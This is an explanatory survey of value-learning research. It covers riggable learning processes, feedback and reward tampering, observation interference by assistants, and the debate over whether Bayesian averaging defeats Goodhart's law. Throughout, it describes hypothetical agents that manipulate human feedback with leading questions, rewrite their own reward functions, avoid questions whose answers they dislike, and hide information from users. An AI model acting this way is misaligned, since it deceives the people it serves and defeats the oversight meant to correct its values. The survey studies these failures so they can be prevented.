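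Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 50%, so it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask. The sandwich drone made a different mistake, which was to judge its later actions by its present weights. The cake agent correctly uses the weights it would hold at the end of each history, but it hasn't updated on the answer, even though it knows what the answer would be. If cakes had been the easy option, the agent would have given up some utility to hear the answer.

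Armstrong proposes a condition that rules this out, which he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every utility function *u* and every action *a*, the probability that the agent expects to give *u* after taking the action must equal the probability it gives *u* now:

$$E\big[P(u\mid a)\big]=P(u)$$

The condition still allows asking to move the probability of the cake hypothesis from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers the two moves equally likely. The cake agent violates the condition because it expects asking to move that probability to 1.

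The condition is not quite strong enough. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier one, which has a 0.5 chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If someone reliable is ready to tell it that the harder option is right, it will avoid the conversation, because afterwards it would make one of the right thing and score only 1. Yet its probability for cake is 0.5 beforehand and, by symmetry, it expects 0.5 afterwards.

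Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact *h*, such as "deaths are easy". If deaths turn out to be easy, an agent that meets this stronger condition gives killing a probability of zero whether or not it has had the conversation, so it gains nothing by avoiding the conversation. He admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

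### Why a correct Bayesian cannot steer its own beliefs

A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* doubts that there is a problem here at all. Scientists don't select their data to support a favourite hypothesis, and evidence about values is still evidence. The mathematics supports the commenter, up to a point. If the agent takes action *a* and may then receive any of several replies *o*, the probability it expects to give *u* afterwards is

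$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,P(u\mid o,a)=\sum_{o}P(u,o\mid a)=P(u\mid a)=P(u)$$

The first two steps follow from the definition of conditional probability. The last step holds if the action has no effect on which utility function is true. An agent can therefore choose a more informative question, but not one that it expects to raise the probability of *u*. If one reply would raise that probability, other replies would lower it enough to keep the expected value the same. When the gardening robot asks about the hedge, it has a 58% chance of ending up about 93% sure that the owner wants the hedge cut and a 42% chance of ending up about 14% sure. The weighted average is 60%, the same as the robot's starting probability.

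The proof uses the same probabilities to predict the replies and to interpret them. Dewey's rule instead has two distributions, *P*₁ for what will happen and *P*₂ for what matters, and doesn't require them to agree about how people respond to the agent.

Suppose the gardening robot can also ask, "Shall I deal with that dangerous hedge?" It has learned from experience that owners reply "cut" 95% of the time, whether or not they want it cut. The reply therefore carries no information, and a correct observation model would leave the probability that the owner wants the cut at 60%. But the designers' observation model assumes that replies are right 90% of the time, however the robot words the question. The payoffs are still +10 for a wanted cut, −30 for an unwanted one and −1 for the interruption.

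| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reply "cut" | 58% | 95% |
| Probability the robot expects to give "wants it cut" afterwards | 60% | 89% |
| Score by the robot's own rule | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Score with a correct observation model | 3.2 | −6.7 |

The robot asks the leading question. It predicts the owner's reply accurately and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The protection fails because the observation model leaves out the robot's influence on the owner.

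A reply to the commenter makes the general point that a true utility function protects against manipulation only if the AI thinks it cannot affect whatever its designers have defined as that function. Defining it safely would take a very advanced AI. An early system is more likely to take its values from something easy to describe, such as an input field that the programmers control, and the AI can affect what they type.

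### Three beliefs about two parents

Armstrong and colleagues formalised this idea. They define a *learning process* as any rule, Bayesian or not, that assigns probabilities to utility functions once a history is complete. An *environment* is a full description of how the world would respond to each thing the agent might do.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the right utility function, or the probabilities of the candidates, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities *P(R | μ)* for each utility function *R* in each environment *μ* such that, for every complete history *h*,

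$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average utility function that the agent expects to end up with, and *unriggable* otherwise.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so it is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child always learns from the answer by the same rule, but the rule's properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

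| The child's prior | Expected score from asking the mother | Expected score from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on "banker" or "doctor" | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

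If the parents agree, the right career is already fixed, and either parent can report it. If the child knows how they disagree, it can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks the mother.

In the middle case, the child's choice of parent helps to create the answer, even though neither parent offers a better average and the child cannot predict the direction of the effect. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while still thinking it may well be in this environment. An uninfluenceable process would therefore have to count banking as certainly right here. But a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is right, so the process would also have to count medicine as certainly right, which is a contradiction.

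A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree and that asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever career is right. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get through the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by either standard, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. They also prove that every riggable process would lead the agent to make one under some relabelling of its utility functions.

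### A coin toss before a game of chess

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. The process is still unriggable, because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win with or without the swap.

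The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games by trying, its expected score is 0.5 without the swap and close to 1 with it. The swap violates Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015, because when the coin lands heads, the agent wants white to win if it leaves the goals alone and black to win if it swaps them.

Despite such cases, the two properties are closely related. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments that predicts the same observations and gives the same average utility function after every history. An agent would therefore behave the same way under both. For the chess agent, the larger set must include environments in which the coin would land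 differently if the agent made the swap.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the equivalent process may learn very strange values. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, Armstrong and colleagues construct these:

| What the parents would say | Utility function in the equivalent process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
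| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

When the mother says "banker", the child gives equal weight to the first and third rows, and their average is the banker's utility function. The child's behaviour is therefore consistent with a world in which the right values already exist and the child discovers them. But in that world, if both parents favour banking, success as a doctor counts against the child, though neither parent said it should. The theorem guarantees that some set of fixed facts would justify the agent's behaviour, but not that those facts are about what anybody wants.

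### What people would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing what the agent has to learn. An agent can't affect instructions that were put in an envelope an hour ago, but if it has to follow whatever instructions the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write them itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling it instead to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

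In general, the designers pick a default policy π₀ and define the right values as those that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The right side depends on the environment and on the default policy, but not on what the agent does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this repair in a simulated 4-by-3 grid. The money for a banker lies directly north of the agent's starting square and the stethoscope for a doctor directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Collecting the prize for the right career earns 10 if that career is banking and 1 if it is medicine, and every turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the careers equal weight. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct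 even if it never asks her. Both agents learned by trial and error, in 1,000 separate runs for each set-up. The table gives the value of the policies they settled on, judged by the mother's answer.

| The agent's prior | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
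| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says: 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says: 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Asks the father and does as he says: 5.2 | The same: 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent travels to hear an answer it already knows, because its values change only when it receives an answer. In the second, it behaves like the cake agent. It knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them, keeps its even split and takes the money. It values this at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, compared with at most 0.9 for becoming a doctor. In the third, it asks the father only because he is nearer, and values its policy at 5.2. It ends up with the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

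These demonstrations show that ordinary learning algorithms will find these strategies when the set-up rewards them. They were run in a world of twelve squares, where the experimenters could write down exactly what would have happened under the default policy. An AI working among people would have to estimate what those people would have said if it had behaved differently, which is much harder.

The repair also makes it difficult to change the learning process later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Armstrong's earlier proposal of *indifference* deals with changes of this kind by compensating the agent for them. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, he imagines persuading someone who gives £10 a day to one charity to give it to another that they consider a tenth as good. The donor loses nothing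 if he gives £9 to the first charity himself. A designer can pay an agent directly in utility. When the agent changes from utility function *u* to *v*, its overall score changes from *u* to

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve as a *v*-maximiser, and the third adds what it would have expected to achieve if it had kept *u*. The change therefore doesn't affect its expected score, so the agent has no reason to seek or resist it.

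This works without any probabilities over utility functions, but it has significant drawbacks. The agent has no incentive to learn, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its current values. Armstrong also cites work suggesting that it might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents that lack it. He notes that stupid criteria for changing the agent's values will lead to stupid changes.

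### Feedback tampering

When developers keep correcting a system as it works, the danger is *feedback tampering*. The agent might prevent the user from giving feedback while it exploits a flaw in its reward model, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyses this with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and the quantities it maximises.

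An agent has both the ability and a reason to influence something only if its decisions affect that thing and that thing affects its reward. When a reward model learns during use, the agent's actions affect the user's feedback, which changes the reward model and therefore the reward. The agent therefore has a reason to control the feedback.

An exception arises when every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions. The feedback can then help the agent only by informing those decisions, so the agent has a reason to make it more informative but no reason to push it in a particular direction.

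Everitt and Hutter use this to design what they call *direct learning*. The reward depends on the user's true utility function, which is fixed and hidden from the agent, and feedback is only evidence about it. In one of their examples, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A standard agent steps on the squares that alter its reward function until it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects those. It would learn nothing from a source it knew was unreliable.

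Their guarantee assumes that the feedback affects the world only through the agent, that the true utility carries no information about how the world works, and that the reward does not depend on the feedback itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, a human gardener also reads the owner's message and starts cutting. Even if all three hold, an agent that wants more informative feedback might get it by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user by force.

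The diagram also assumes that the agent interprets the feedback correctly. The designers of any value learner have to supply its observation model, and Everitt and Hutter point out that the usual formula for noisy human choice does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. The gardening robot, for example, can keep improving its forecast of how owners reply to leading questions, because it sees the replies, but it has no comparable way to improve the designers' 90% figure. As an agent gets better at predicting people, the gap in accuracy between its forecasts of feedback and its interpretation of that feedback is therefore likely to grow.

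With the counterfactual design, nobody has to write an observation model by hand. If the way people give feedback is stable, an agent can learn it and predict what they would have said under the default policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction if people would have had no reason to make it under that policy. Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent has an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as if nobody will alter that process. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process if it works badly.

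### An assistant that hides things to help

The agents discussed so far interfere with evidence to get values that suit them, but an AI can also have a reason to interfere when its goal is exactly right. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies *assistance games*, in which a human and an AI share a utility function that only the human knows. In the paper's version, each player may also see things the other can't. An action interferes with the human's observations if it leaves the human with less information than another action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

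Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. Suppose it installs software with a 50% chance of success, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, the human's best choice is not to run the experiment, which is worth 0. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though it may reveal a failure. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the human also plays optimally.

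This changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. In another example, a human wants to install one of up to ten versions of a program and sees a list of those available. Only the assistant knows which will work on the machine, and it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. The best assistant removes the ones that won't work.

Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with Good's result that free information cannot hurt by considering the assistant's whole policy as well as its single actions. A shortened list contains more information than the full one for someone who knows that the assistant removes only the versions that won't work, but less for someone who doesn't know the policy. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, judged as a whole, does not interfere. If the assistant can send messages freely,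 it need not take single actions that interfere either, though they note that people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

The second reason for interference is that it can help the assistant learn a human's preferences. For example, a human has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and slightly about who made the processors. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the slight preference. If the assistant alters the display so that one of them appears to be a graphics machine, her choice reveals the strong preference, which the assistant needs because it will later choose a machine for her.

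This interference remains even when one considers the assistant's whole policy. The human and the assistant could avoid it with a code, in which the human picks the first machine to signal that she likes graphics chips, but people who simply choose what they prefer won't follow it. If she can tell the assistant what she likes, and it can tell her what it knows, the assistant no longer needs to interfere.

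Human error gives a third reason. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Under the formula for noisy choice with β = 1, someone who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and nearly always chooses correctly, for an average of about 3.93. Someone who reads the manual makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1 and averages about 3.86, so the best assistant supplies the summary.

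Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, where the person and the assistant each know different facts about them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. With more private information, it did best by hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what the person knows about it. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five and so made the choice itself.

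They call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. That defence is weak for the woman choosing a computer, who takes the display at face value. The results also imply that tampering is harder to detect in practice, because an assistant that hides information to help someone may change the screen in the same way as one that hides it to steer its own learning.

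### Wrong values that nobody influenced

An uninfluenceable learning process must base the AI's values on facts that the AI can't change, but those facts don't have to be the right ones. For example, a process that sets the AI's utility function from the roll of a die is uninfluenceable if somebody rolled the die before switching the AI on.

The same is true of evidence that looks much more sensible. If the village hall's rater had made all 1,000 labels before anyone built the cleaning robot, the robot could not have influenced any of them, but the labels would still favour the proxy by 55 nats. The AI would also still be unable to tell a message about its goal from what the message is about.

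The counterfactual repair has the same limit. In the small grid, the agent takes the mother's word as correct because the experimenters chose a default policy that goes to her. If they had chosen one that goes to the father, the same agent in the same world would have collected the stethoscope whenever he said "doctor", whatever she thought. Both agents are uninfluenceable, and nothing in the mathematics makes one parent the right one to ask. Designers would also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms that the agent can apply to the real world, which Armstrong and colleagues say is far beyond the scope of their work.

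## Does averaging over possible values prevent over-optimisation?

Even if an AI has reliable evidence about people's values and can't influence that evidence, it still has to choose a plan. Dewey's rule picks the plan with the highest average value across the AI's hypotheses. If the AI searches through millions of plans, the one it picks may have an average higher than its true value.

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI that properly accounts for its uncertainty has no Goodhart problem left. Abram Demski disagreed, arguing that a weighted average of imperfect utility functions is itself an imperfect utility function, and that optimising it hard is still dangerous. Some solid mathematics supports Armstrong's position.

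### Why the top score disappoints

Suppose the cleaning robot tries a hundred routines. Their true values, *V*, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The camera gives each routine a score, *U*, which equals *V* plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance *s*².

If *s* is 1, the highest of the hundred scores will be about 3.5 on average, but the routine with that score will be worth only about 1.8. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*.

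The Bayesian remedy is to reduce each score by the right amount before believing it:

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{u}{1+s^2}$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. With *s* = 1, a score of 4 means an expected value of 2. Some routines that score 4 will turn out better than 2 and some worse, but an agent that expects 2 is not disappointed on average.

Shrinkage can also change which option has the highest expected value. If one routine scores 4 on a bad camera with *s* = 2, and another scores 2 on a good camera with *s* = 0.5, their expected values are 0.8 and 1.6, so the agent should choose the second routine despite its lower score.

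A research team at AI Safety Camp gives the general result in its *AISC team report* (2023). Let *W(a)* be the expected true value of plan *a* given everything the agent has observed, let *a*<sub>U</sub> be the plan with the highest raw score, and let *a*<sub>W</sub> be the plan with the highest *W*. If the raw scores are right on average for any fixed plan, and the agent's beliefs are correct, then under mild conditions

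$$E[U(a_U)]>E[V(a_U)]\qquad\text{but}\qquad E[W(a_W)]=E[V(a_W)]$$

The raw score overstates the value of the plan it selects, while the Bayesian estimate does not, no matter how many plans the agent compares. The chosen plan may still turn out badly, but no other choice was better given what the agent knew.

### When the errors are not what the agent thinks

All of this depends on the agent being right about the noise. If it believes that *s* is 1 when *s* is really 2, it will think a routine that scores 4 is worth 2, when the routine is worth 0.8. It would then choose that routine over one known to be worth 1.

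The agent can't identify this mistake from the scores alone. With *s* = 2, the scores have variance 5 instead of the 2 it expected, but they would also have variance 5 if the routines' values had variance 4 and the noise had variance 1. In that case, a routine that scored 4 would have an expected value of 3.2. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs a separate check on what some routines are really worth.

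The AI Safety Camp team calls the result a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent wants to maximise the correct *W* but has only an estimate of it, so it is maximising a proxy again. It could add a probability distribution over its possible mistakes about *W*, but that distribution would also be an estimate. The team hopes that the first level of Bayesian reasoning narrows the gap, but doubts that further levels help, because the first estimate should already contain everything the agent knows.

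Errors do more damage when they have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose 99 scores in 100 have ordinary noise with *s* = 1, but one in 100 comes from a broken camera whose errors have a standard deviation of 100.

| Score | Expected value if *s* is always 1 | Expected value if *s* is always 2 | Expected value if one camera in 100 is broken |
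|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

An agent that knows about the broken cameras looks for scores near 5 and ignores a score of 10. An agent that assumes *s* = 1 picks the routine with the highest score. In a search of a million routines, that score will be around 385 and the agent will expect a value of about 190, but the routine will be about as good as one picked at random.

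In one of the team's examples, a score's errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, while true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An option that scores 0.4 is most likely worth about 0.4, but one that scores 0.6 is most likely worth about −0.4. A higher score can therefore be evidence of a lower true value, even in the middle of the range.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the correlation between score and true value among top scorers when errors are independent of true value. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If values are bounded and errors follow a power law, which has very heavy tails, the correlation becomes negative. If values have sufficiently heavier tails than errors, high scores remain excellent evidence of high value.

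A high overall correlation is therefore weak reassurance. By the paper's rule of thumb for bounded values and heavy-tailed errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive if it is used to select more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The paper also simulates 100,000 algorithms that recommend content to a user. The measure used to compare them underestimates how addictive the content is, but its correlation with the true goal is still 0.8. The algorithm that the measure ranks highest has a true score of 986, while the highest true score is 56,539.

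Errors can also depend on the true value. A further theorem considers errors that average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. In this case, the expected true value falls without limit as the selection becomes stricter.

### Armstrong's case and Demski's reply

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to cross a room to reach a flag. When people penalise it for running over a baby, it avoids the baby and crushes some vases. If people then forbid crushing vases, it will crush something else they forgot to mention.

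He proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of what people value. From other labelled examples, it might estimate that people value about one object in six, and value it about a tenth as much as a baby. It would then take a longer route around objects that nobody has mentioned.

People also tend to underestimate how much they have left out. In Armstrong's example, they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, and stop there, although in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that notices this pattern of corrections can infer the final figure of one in three. Armstrong concludes that if an AI accounted for all our uncertainty in this way, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

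Armstrong allows that some human uncertainty may not fit into the AI's model. A commenter asked how the AI could discover an error that nobody had thought to be uncertain about. In the commenter's example, people confidently assign zero value to a kind of computation that is in fact terrible. Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped. He wanted an AI that would not behave too badly, even if it never worked out exactly what people value.

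In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) starts from the concern that makes proxies worrying, that a nearly right utility function can be dangerous to optimise. Averaging several such functions, as a value learner does to get *Ū*, produces another nearly right function. *Ū* may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why it should not fail eventually.

Demski had earlier written that Bayesian estimates defeat the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim. The proof that a Bayesian agent is not predictably disappointed uses the agent's own prior to define "predictably". If that prior is wrong, the agent may repeatedly find that its estimates were too high, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee that it will ever correct them.

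He grants that maximising the average would be the best policy if the true utility function had been drawn from the designers' distribution. But an AI is a small part of the world it has to model, so its distribution will leave things out.

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agrees that the pool has to contain the right values. He plans to guarantee this by defining "the right values" as whatever a specified procedure constructs from observations and a set of normative assumptions, so that a large enough pool must contain them. He adds that the designers do not have to foresee every future problem, because they can specify values by which a problem will count as one when it arises.

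Demski answers that designers may have to do without such an enormous pool, and that people don't exactly have a utility function anyway. Armstrong's definition gives the AI a definite target, but the target is only as good as the procedure somebody chose.

### Outvoting the truth

Even if the truth is in the pool, the average can sacrifice it. Suppose the true utility function has a weight of 0.3 and its rivals share the remaining 0.7. One plan is worth +10 to every rival and −20 to the true function. A compromise is worth 0.5 to all of them. The first plan scores

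$$0.7\times10+0.3\times(-20)=1$$

so it beats the compromise. A small change in the weights can reverse the result. If the true function had a weight of 0.32, the plan would score 0.4 and the AI would choose the compromise.

Demski first estimates that the true function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. If every function is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the plan that is best for the true function scores at least *w*, the function's weight, on the weighted average. A plan that is as bad as possible for the true function scores at most 1 − *w*. The first plan is certain to beat the second only if *w* is above one half.

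This is a worst case, because plausible hypotheses usually overlap. They all generalise from the same data, so a plan that is terrible for one will often be bad for others. Demski thinks this might support a better guarantee, but he doubts that overlap is enough by itself.

Armstrong objects that the estimate assumes losses grow roughly in proportion to what is lost. Many people think human values are fragile, meaning that losing one important ingredient, such as conscious experience, would ruin everything else. If the plan removes such an ingredient, its value under the true function might be −100 instead of −20. The plan then scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, and the AI rejects it.

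In this example, any loss greater than about 22 is enough. But a more powerful search may find a plan worth +1,000 under the rival hypotheses. That plan scores 0.7 × 1,000 − 30 = 670, so the AI accepts it despite the steep loss. Armstrong's reply therefore works only if gains level off under every hypothesis as resources grow. He has such functions in mind, and describes one whose value depends mainly on whichever important feature is doing worst.

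False hypotheses can also contain steep losses. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 assigns the compromise a value of −100, while every other hypothesis in the pool still assigns it 0.5. The compromise then scores about −0.5, so the AI would do nothing instead. Designers who add steep losses to protect important values have to be fairly sure which values are important, and have to put the losses on the same scale as the rival hypotheses' gains.

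A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* gives a different defence of averaging. Suppose an AI is unsure whether to maximise endorphins in the brain or life satisfaction. Life satisfaction, the real goal, usually comes with endorphins, so a plan that achieves it does fairly well on both measures, while flooding brains with endorphins does well on only one.

Demski replies with an AI that assigns 50% probability to each of two goals, maximising paperclips and maximising staples. It has no reason to serve both. Suppose it has enough metal for 100 paperclips or 100 staples, and an object that works as both takes three times as much metal. Making only paperclips has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while making 33 combined objects scores 33 whichever goal is right. The AI therefore uses all its metal for one goal, despite a 50% chance that it is the wrong one.

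Diminishing returns would change this too. If each goal's value were the square root of the number of objects, 100 paperclips would score 0.5 × 10 = 5, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples would score about 7.1, so the AI would divide the metal.

An AI can also combine its hypotheses without averaging them. Demski mentions multiplying the values together after raising each to the power of its weight. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the rivals and 0.01 to the true function, while another is worth 2 to all of them. The averages are about 7 and 2, but the products are

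$$10^{0.7}\times0.01^{0.3}\approx1.26\qquad\text{and}\qquad2^{0.7}\times2^{0.3}=2$$

The product is highest for the compromise, and it falls to zero if the value under any one hypothesis is zero. Multiplying one hypothesis's numbers by ten would not change the ranking, so the designers no longer need a common scale. They still have to decide what counts as zero under each hypothesis, and a false hypothesis can rule out a good plan if the plan's value under it is exactly zero.

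### Plans unlike anything in the evidence

Another commenter expects the average to favour plans that score well under many hypotheses. If a plan scored very badly under even one plausible hypothesis, the AI would benefit from asking its overseer before going ahead. Demski replies that there is a limit to what the AI will give up for answers, and that some hypotheses may differ in ways that no available evidence can reveal. Once it stops asking, it will optimise whatever mixture of hypotheses remains.

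He also expects a powerful search to move away from familiar plans. The hypotheses agree about plans like those in the evidence, so no familiar plan scores much higher than the rest. Unfamiliar plans are far more numerous and the hypotheses disagree about them, so the plans with the highest average scores are likely to be unfamiliar.

Suppose the best familiar plan has a value of 0.9 under each of ten equally weighted hypotheses. The value of each unfamiliar plan under each hypothesis is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An AI that searches a million unfamiliar plans will find one whose average value across the hypotheses is about 1.54, and will choose it over the familiar plan.

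If one of the ten hypotheses is true and each is equally likely, this is a good choice, because the plan's expected true value is 1.54, with about a 5% chance that it is below zero. But if the truth is outside the pool and also assigns unfamiliar plans independent values, the expected true value is 0, and the AI has given up a plan worth 0.9. The gamble is worth taking if the chance that the pool contains the truth is above about 58%.

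Armstrong and Demski are both right about part of this example. Averaging reduces errors that differ between hypotheses, and it gives the correct answer when the true hypothesis is in the pool and the weights are right. But it cannot reveal that none of the ten hypotheses has a sound basis for scoring a new kind of plan.

### Correcting the scores

Demski thinks calibrated learning handles the regressional form of Goodhart's law better than Bayesian learning does. A calibrated agent checks its estimates against outcomes and corrects any consistent bias. If plans it estimates at above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it lowers those estimates, and its best remaining options might then be plans estimated at 0.989.

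The agent needs many past cases to do this, so calibration helps little with kinds of plans the agent has rarely or never tried. It also needs someone to measure true values afterwards. If the village hall's rater made those measurements from the doorway, the robot would become calibrated about how clean halls look from there rather than how clean they are.

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares extreme plans to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data in an odd way and then fails on new data. The post suggests that remedies for overfitting could also help against extreme plans.

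Calibration corrects an agent's estimates after it makes mistakes, but an agent can also be pessimistic in advance. It can estimate how uncertain each plan's value is and lower its estimate more for more uncertain plans. Suppose one plan has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimated value of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 1 and 2.4, so the agent chooses the second plan.

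How much to subtract depends on how many plans the agent compares. The largest of 40 independent normal errors is usually a little over 2 standard deviations, while the largest of 200,000 is usually about 4.5. Particle physicists make a similar correction for the look-elsewhere effect when they search many places for a signal. An ideal Bayesian agent would not need this correction, because its estimates would already include the right amount of shrinkage. For an approximate one, the correction is useful but hard to get exactly right, since plans often share sources of error.

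Pessimism works well in the example with ten hypotheses. Their values for the plan that won on average have a standard deviation of about 0.95, so subtracting two standard deviations lowers its score from 1.54 to about −0.4, and the familiar plan wins. This works even if none of the ten hypotheses is true, because their disagreement shows that the plan is unfamiliar. But the AI will now look for unfamiliar plans to which all ten hypotheses happen to give similarly high values, and a large enough search will find one.

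### Planning for the worst hypothesis

A more extreme rule ignores the weights and scores each plan by its lowest value under any hypothesis. In the earlier example, the plan that is worth −20 under the true function scores −20, so the compromise wins. But a single false hypothesis can then rule out any plan, however improbable that hypothesis is.

Armstrong considers this rule in a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He imagines an AI that knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. Some may be good to have more of, some may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and some may be disastrous in large amounts, such as suffering. His Bayesian mixture adds up the first kind, reduces the total if a necessary variable fails, and subtracts an exponentially growing penalty for the disastrous kind.

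He finds that overestimating how many of the candidates matter usually does little harm. But leaving a variable out of the mixture brings back the full Goodhart problem, because the AI will set that variable to whatever value helps with the others. Treating a necessary variable as merely nice to have can be just as bad.

The worst-case rule can be very wasteful. Suppose the AI has a trillion trillion variables that might be necessary, and only one is. The rule excludes any plan in which even one of these variables fails, whatever the benefits. If one has already failed, an AI following the rule would sacrifice almost everything good for a tiny chance of restoring it.

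Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason for caution can put that reason into the mixture. If averaging seems likely to cause a disaster, the designers can ask how bad it would be and what they would give up to avoid it, then change the utility functions accordingly. He admits that he has not fully proved this, and that a simple minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever in trying to write down all their trade-offs.

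That concession is important because his argument works only for dangers that somebody can describe. A commenter adds a case where averaging may mislead even when the danger can be described. A driver must cross ground where an opponent has laid mines to hit as many vehicles as possible. The driver cannot treat the mines as randomly placed, because the opponent has tried to predict the route. The best response is to plan for the worst placement and choose a route partly at random.

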